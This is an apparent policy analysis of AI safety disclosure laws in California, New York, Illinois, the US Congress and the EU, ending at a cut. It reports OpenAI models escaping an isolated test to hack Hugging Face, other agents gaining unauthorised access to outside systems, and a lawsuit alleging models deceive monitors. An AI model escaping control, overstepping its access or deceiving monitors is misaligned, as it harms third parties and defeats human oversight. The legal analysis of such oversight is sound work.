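SB 53 also requires documents that the public does not get. They go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Permanently online, with material changes published within 30 days | Everyone |
| Basic facts about a model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | Everyone |
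| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Large developers | By the day of release | Everyone |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Officials with a specific need to know |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | The office, and other authorities to which the state passes it |

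The summaries of internal use are the only SB 53 document likely to cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2 before its release. The legislature exempted them from the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. It also exempted incident reports and reports from employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation. Its reason was that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unrepaired security flaw secret. But the exemption has no end date, so it still covers a summary years later, when the company has retired the model and the reason is a poor one.

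The exemption lists only those three kinds of report. Someone might therefore still be able to request the number of reports the office has received, or its own correspondence about how to handle them, subject to the usual exemptions.

The state may, but need not, pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office may also accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own, even if that scheme doesn't require copies of reports to be sent to California.

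### Redactions, false statements and fines

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. This improves on the Seoul commitments, under which a company could withhold results without telling anyone. The developer must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator in 2030 should still be able to find the full version of a document from 2026.

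However, nobody has to approve a redaction beforehand, and a company that publishes a summary may hardly need to redact. OpenAI calls its account of cyber safeguards in the GPT-5.3-Codex card "a public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". The internal report includes details that OpenAI considers unsuitable for publication, such as information useful to attackers. Because the public version was written as a shorter document, OpenAI did not need to black anything out. The law requires only summaries of test results, so a developer can probably omit a detail in the same way without having to explain why.

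The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a banned statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that omits the seven basic facts has broken the law but owes no fine under it. For the smallest company the clause covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a report six months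 late might be one violation or many.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, but a journalist, researcher or customer who notices a missing report can write to the attorney general's office. The penalty alone is unlikely to worry the leading developers much. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk might worry them more, especially if they have shareholders.

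### How a company's own framework becomes binding

A large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators, how it responds to incidents and how it manages risks from internal use. The state does not approve the framework or set its thresholds, but the developer must comply with what it wrote. The attorney general can therefore enforce a promise that the company first drafted as voluntary.

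OpenAI's critics tried to use SB 53 within weeks. On February 10, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own framework required.

The wording at issue is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that describes the risk and lists the safeguards for each level of danger. For "High" cybersecurity capability, the safeguards include ones against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High, and its staff were using it internally, so the Midas Project concluded from this entry that the requirement applied.

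OpenAI relied on the column that describes the risk. Its text begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and goes on to explain that a model able to get past OpenAI's technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage all other risks. In the framework, long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm, without human direction. OpenAI argued that it had always meant the safeguards to apply only to a model with both abilities. A second table gives this reading some support, because its row on long-range autonomy provides for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model is also High in any of the main risk categories.

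The critics' reading is more natural, because people look for a table's requirements in the requirements column and would not expect a condition in the next column to limit them. At least one outsider had read the table that way before anyone had a stake in the answer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards, though it added "probably" to its summary of the rule. OpenAI's reading also has some basis in the text, since the phrase it quotes had been in the document since 2025. A judge could reasonably find the text ambiguous.

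OpenAI would still have to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" it in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts had confirmed this. The proxies included TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The system card contains evidence on both sides. The model failed every one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, which fits OpenAI's view. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, observed that the model was still finding new results after tens of hours of work.

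OpenAI classed the model as High in cybersecurity without definite proof because it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, which it admitted it could not measure well, its own reading would also have required the safeguards.

OpenAI also made what looks like a concession in the card. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the critics' reading is correct, OpenAI came close to documenting its own breach. Good faith might reduce the fine, but it would not necessarily protect OpenAI from liability, because that defence applies to misleading statements and not to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

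OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and has taken no publicly known action over GPT-5.3-Codex since. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but that case concerned the Hugging Face hack and rested on unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Ten months after the Midas Project's complaint, there is still no ruling on how precisely developers must follow what they have published.

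### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework for the purposes of SB 53 and the public summary of the company's safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains in use. In announcing the change, OpenAI described the older document as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

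The two documents define the most dangerous level of hacking ability in almost the same words. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework includes no such promise for its top tier, but states more generally that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It also omits the disputed line that tied misalignment safeguards to High cybersecurity capability.

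If OpenAI is right about which document counts, it has put its most specific promises beyond the attorney general's power to enforce. Press descriptions also changed. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In July, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, not a legal requirement.

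OpenAI may be wrong, because the statute defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also applies wherever a developer makes them. Still, the attorney general would have a harder case than if OpenAI had kept a single document.

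Critics can more easily accuse a company of a breach when it publishes precise rules and candid system cards than when its rules are vague, which is awkward for a transparency law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that SB 53 requires little more than that companies adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. That is roughly correct, and it gives companies a reason to choose a plan that is easy to follow.

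### Why the Hugging Face hack triggered no duty

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, broke out of an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The public learned about it because OpenAI announced it on July 21 (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

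One might expect a law about dangerous AI to require a report when an AI system hacks another company. But the state took the view that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
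- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death or injury. The hack was an autonomous cyberattack, a kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk covers, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

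Deception is the only part of the definition that leaves much room for argument. The state could reasonably argue that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving the developer. But OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. Models that can escape and attack a company unaided also seem to show a higher risk of catastrophe. In its November lawsuit, the state itself alleged that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If that was true of the agents in July, the case for a mandatory report is stronger than the state's position suggests.

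Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the escape, the Office of Emergency Services would have kept the report confidential. The law's other duties would not have informed the public either. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, but they do not have to update it if the model later misbehaves. If OpenAI assessed the escape as a risk of internal use, its summary also went to that office in confidence.

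The hack also revived the February argument. According to Nolan, the models reportedly worked on their own for days, which is hard to reconcile with a lack of long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI had built stronger models by then, so the hack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. But OpenAI could no longer use the February defence for its newer models.

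Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, reported that SB 53 also did not cover cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The same was true of a case from May in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it from Reuters in September, about four months later.

### What OpenAI asked the state to change

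Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called on August 3 for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21 OpenAI proposed changes to SB 53, the first major developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed a stricter bill in 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and it supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

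OpenAI wanted the law to apply to models during training and evaluation. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked for mandatory monitoring for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

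This would close part of the gap by dropping the idea that a model is dangerous only after release or after a disaster. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, usually a critic of OpenAI, welcomed it for that reason. But Delangue had asked for disclosure, while the passages Engadget quotes are about monitoring and security. A company could monitor its models closely, detect an intrusion and still tell nobody except the victim. The definition of a serious incident also covers only attacks on third parties, so it would not include a model that broke into its own developer's research systems and went no further.

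Some observers suspected that OpenAI was using the proposal to advertise how powerful its models were. That may have been a motive, but the proposal would have burdened OpenAI as well as its rivals, and it could be a good proposal even if OpenAI made it out of self-interest.

The California legislature was in the last days of its session, and no amendment appears to have passed. On September 9, Pho still described the law as not covering the hacks. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thought Newsom should have signed the earlier one, which would have required outside auditors to check whether companies followed their safety protocols. A spokesperson for the governor replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

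### What the state has done with the filings

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), the most detailed study of how California could put SB 53 into practice, explains the theory behind the law. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law is therefore supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies are then meant to verify what the companies tell them.

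The law relies heavily on what developers report and provides few ways to check it. It gives the Office of Emergency Services summaries, but no express power to demand the tests behind them, and it does not require outside audits. The attorney general can investigate, but usually needs some reason to suspect a breach, and the best evidence of one may be in material the company has not published. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They also treat basic matters as open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic, so at least some of the people who will settle these questions know the arguments well.

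Outsiders have so far had little information for judging how the filing system works. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where developers submit internal-use summaries and anyone can report an incident. The page does not list the number of reports received or the companies that have filed.

The law requires the office to report on critical safety incidents each year, beginning on January 1, 2027. The office must combine and anonymise the information, so the public will not find out which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) pointed out. The report will cover only critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, so it will leave out the Hugging Face hack if the state keeps to its reading of the definition.

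## New York, Illinois and the legal challenges to disclosure laws

Within a year, New York and Illinois passed laws modeled on California's, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit starting in 2028. How much information these laws produce will also depend on the federal courts and Congress. Companies can argue that compulsory disclosure violates their constitutional rights, and the Trump administration wants to stop states from regulating AI development at all.

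### What the two states add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on March 27, 2026. The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

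The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0, and the Senate passed it by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds, and the same definition of catastrophic risk, as the other two laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
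|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit duties start on January 1, 2028 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
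| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| First official report on incidents due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The shorter deadlines help officials more than the public, because both states exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. Both also copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have triggered a report in either state.

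New York's requirements for a safety framework are slightly stricter than Illinois's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" ten subjects, while Illinois requires only a description of how the company "approaches" them. A regulator could use New York's wording to challenge a vague framework.

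New York's power to make rules may matter more. The new office may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. This might let it require developers to publish test scores without new legislation, although developers would argue that the law only lets the office "consider" such requirements.

The New York text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use "pursuant to" section 1421 from freedom-of-information requests, but section 1422 is what requires those reports. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, though a journalist might still request the reports and argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

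New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed their annual or biennial ownership statements. Until now, outsiders have had to estimate which companies pass the computing threshold, but a company on the list will have accepted that the law applies to it.

Illinois requires developers to publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare many reports at once, though it can't supply missing scores.

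Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share the same core template. John Bailey compared them for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets, and approves of the approach. The institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

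### Illinois's audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they have complied with its section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, as Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

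The auditor has to judge whether the company followed the rules, not whether its model is safe. The auditor doesn't have to rerun any tests, and a company that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reporting, because that is in a different section of the law.

The audit could still be valuable to anyone interested in test results, because an auditor can hardly tell whether a company's published summaries are honest without comparing them with the results. California doesn't require anyone to make that comparison.

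#### Who may audit

An early version of the bill included few rules about who could do the audits. The Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in it would stop the person next door from doing them, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators added requirements the following week. Some advocates disliked the changes because they wanted all three states to follow the same framework.

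The final law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

No public body licenses the auditors or approves a developer's choice of auditor. The developer picks the auditor, pays it, and can replace it the next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem. METR avoids part of it by refusing payment for evaluations, but it relies on free use of companies' models. Because the law does not define "financial interest", it is unclear whether METR would qualify as an auditor.

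#### What the auditor sees

The developer must give the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published under the law. The law doesn't mention transcripts or internal memos. An auditor could argue that it needs them to check a summary, but the developer could reply that the scores are enough.

The developer may also ban the auditor from taking notes, making copies or removing documents, and may require it to work on the developer's premises. These precautions are reasonable for a transcript about designing a pathogen, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have to check a long technical record largely from memory.

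#### What the public gets

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority;
- who took part in the audit and what conflicts of interest they had;
- the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed.

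After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California and with the same duty to explain them. Officials also get the redacted copy, and the law does not entitle them to the full one. If they do obtain an unredacted report or working papers, the law exempts those documents from freedom-of-information requests. The legislature presumably expected the attorney general to obtain them in an investigation.

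An auditor who thinks a redaction goes too far may have no way to tell anyone, because the developer can impose confidentiality. Under Anthropic's voluntary arrangement of October 2026, METR can dispute a redaction in public. The Illinois law would have been better with the same rule.

Even a redacted audit could settle arguments that remain unresolved. An auditor of OpenAI in early 2026 would have had to decide whether the company's framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and to describe any material deviation from the framework. California's attorney general could read such a report as easily as Illinois's could, and use it as a reason to investigate, since a company will usually have the same framework in both states.

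Suppose Fennick 4 came out in 2028 with a published summary that called its biological risks "well controlled". The auditor would find the two scores above the danger threshold and the memo about the experts' disagreement. If Fennick had skipped a further review that its framework required above that threshold, the auditor's report would have to include that. Fennick might be able to black out the scores on public safety grounds, but it would have trouble using those grounds to hide the skipped review.

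### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, including speech by companies. Some disclosure laws are easier for a state to defend than others, depending on what they force a company to say.

States can most easily require businesses to disclose plain facts about a product or service. In the leading case, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what a business offers if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Ohio's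 aim was to prevent deception, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has accepted other aims, such as public health.

If the speech is commercial but the information is not purely factual and uncontroversial, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to. Outside commercial speech, a law that dictates what someone must say usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive law would serve it.

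In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a California disclosure law failed at this last stage. The law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit reversed because it thought a company could not complete the report without revealing its opinion on what counts as hate speech or disinformation and how to treat it. The court held that the reports were probably not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found that the law required more disclosure than was necessary for transparency. For instance, a company could disclose whether it moderated a category without defining it.

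A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against another California law, which required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the law made companies give an opinion on potential harm, which is uncomfortably close to what developers do in an AI risk assessment.

#### Test results and opinions on risk

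A duty to publish test results should fall under the lenient test. A model's success in 12 of 15 simulated attacks is a fact about a product on sale. People may argue over what the number means, but publishing it doesn't commit the developer to a side in a political or moral dispute. A developer could object that a bare score misleads. This is sometimes true, as the changing scores on Anthropic's virology quiz show, but the developer can publish an explanation with the score.

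The state's case is weaker on whether a safety report is commercial speech. The report isn't an advertisement, and the Ninth Circuit was unwilling to treat X's reports as one. The state could reply that developers publish system cards when they launch a product and that customers use them to choose between models.

A duty to state an opinion on risk is much easier to attack than a duty to disclose test scores. A law requiring a company to state whether its model might cause a catastrophe would compel a prediction on which experts disagree, in terms the state had defined. After *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, a court might well apply strict scrutiny. The state could still win, because preventing mass deaths is among the most compelling government interests and few people would consider the definition of a biological weapon a matter of political opinion. However, the company would argue that the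 state could have demanded the scores instead.

The three state laws are somewhere in between. They require summaries of assessments that a company carried out under its own framework, so the company chooses its thresholds and its wording. But the state defined "catastrophic risk", and the result of a risk assessment is usually a judgement. A state could probably compel test scores most easily, yet none of the three laws expressly requires them.

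A developer could also object to Illinois's future requirement that it post an auditor's criticism on its own website. That objection seems weaker, since listed companies have long published auditors' opinions of their accounts.

### xAI's case against California

The case testing some of these arguments concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the datasets they used. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

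xAI made three constitutional claims, which IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* sets out. It argued that the law compels speech, that it takes property without compensation, and that it is too vague to follow. In a motion to block the law while the case proceeded, xAI wrote that AB 2013 would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

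The property argument applies to information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. The law protects such information as a trade secret, and courts treat trade secrets as property. Publishing a secret destroys its value, so if a state forces a company to do that, the company can argue that the state has taken its property and owes it compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in early March 2026. He held that xAI could sue because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But the property claim required xAI to show that the information was a trade secret, and the judge found its account too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort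 to generalizations and hypotheticals".

As Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, the judge decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. The judge did not rule that the law is constitutional, and xAI can still try to prove its case with better evidence.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a brief that called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answered in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld (2026), *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, sided with the state, arguing that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute,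 *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

At the hearing on November 18, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case. They cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Those decisions suggest that *X Corp.* has not made disclosure laws in general hard to defend. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and judges sometimes rule differently than their questions suggest.

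#### What the case means for safety tests

A developer that wanted to keep safety results secret would face the same demand for specifics. It would have to identify a detail, show that rivals did not know it, and explain why secrecy made it valuable. A company might be able to do this for a clever testing method, but it would be harder for a score, because a competitor could learn little from it about how to build the model. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws also let developers redact trade secrets, so a company would have to explain why redaction did not already protect the information.

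Older cases support both sides. Supporters of AB 2013 compare it to an ingredient label, as does *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026). But in 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each tobacco brand, because it took the companies' trade secrets without compensation. In a 1984 case about Monsanto's pesticide data, however, the Supreme Court held that a company cannot expect secrecy for data it submits when the law already allows the government to disclose them. The pesticide case seems closer to safety testing, because the data concerned health and safety rather than a recipe.

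If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer* and upholds the refusal to block AB 2013, California will find it easier to defend at least the factual parts of SB 53. If it rules only that xAI brought too little evidence, other developers will learn little from the decision except that they need to bring more. Neither ruling would bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

### Federal attempts to override the states

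Under the doctrine of preemption, federal law overrides conflicting state law. The override normally has to come from a statute passed by Congress or a regulation that a statute authorises, so a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

The first attempts to preempt state AI laws came in Congress. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but 99 senators voted to remove it (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). A second attempt also failed. By March 2026 Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of bills on children's online safety (PYMNTS, *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*).

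#### Orders and lawsuits

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify such laws. The Justice Department created the task force in January, but Commerce's review was still stalled in May (National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*).

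In March 2026 the White House published a nonbinding framework for Congress, under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported that states would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children and consumers. Safety testing is part of developing a model, so legislation based on the framework would threaten the California, New York and Illinois laws.

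In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

Lawsuits may already have led one state to weaken its law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and Colorado replaced it in May before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new version lacked "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado may have had other reasons for the change, but a state that expects years of litigation has a reason to accept a weaker law.

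#### The bills in Congress

The more serious proposals combine preemption with federal disclosure duties. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, before releasing a model, large developers would have had to publish which risks they had assessed, the results, and what they had done in response. Licensed auditors with full access to records and staff would have checked compliance every six months, and penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day.

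On paper, that would give the public more than Illinois does, but the transparency and audit duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

The two representatives introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. It would preserve existing laws of general application, along with rules for businesses that use AI.

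The bill's assessments would also go further than those in Illinois, where an auditor only has to check whether a company followed its framework. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the very largest developers would need a licensed organisation to judge whether their frameworks, if followed, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

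#### Where this stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a statute overriding state AI laws. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, including 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump can veto what passes, so a federal AI law will still need Republican support when the new Congress meets in January. The New York and Illinois laws take effect the same month.

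At a debate in Washington on December 1, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology industry association, argued for a consistent national standard, saying that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year preemption clause, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Schruers's argument is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because the three states use nearly the same definitions and place their main duties on large companies.

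Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act. In a summary dated November 19, she proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. Someone would then have to decide which state laws count as more protective. If Congress required audits twice a year but let companies keep the reports private, Illinois's law, which requires a single audit and a redacted public report, would be weaker on audit frequency but stronger on disclosure.

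## The European Union's reports to regulators

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice tells officials in Brussels much more about its safety tests than any American state requires, but European law requires it to tell the public less than California law does. A German journalist may therefore learn more about a new model from the summary the developer posted to comply with California's SB 53 than from anything the EU made it publish.

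### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are among the most capable models and could cause harm that spreads widely across the EU. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the developer must keep technical documentation that includes its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office, part of the European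 Commission (the EU's executive), supervises these models.

The two articles require a developer to publish only one document about a model, a summary of the content used to train it. The summary is useful to copyright holders but contains no safety results.

These duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus and dating from July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the trouble with the high-risk rules partly to late technical standards.

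### What a model report contains

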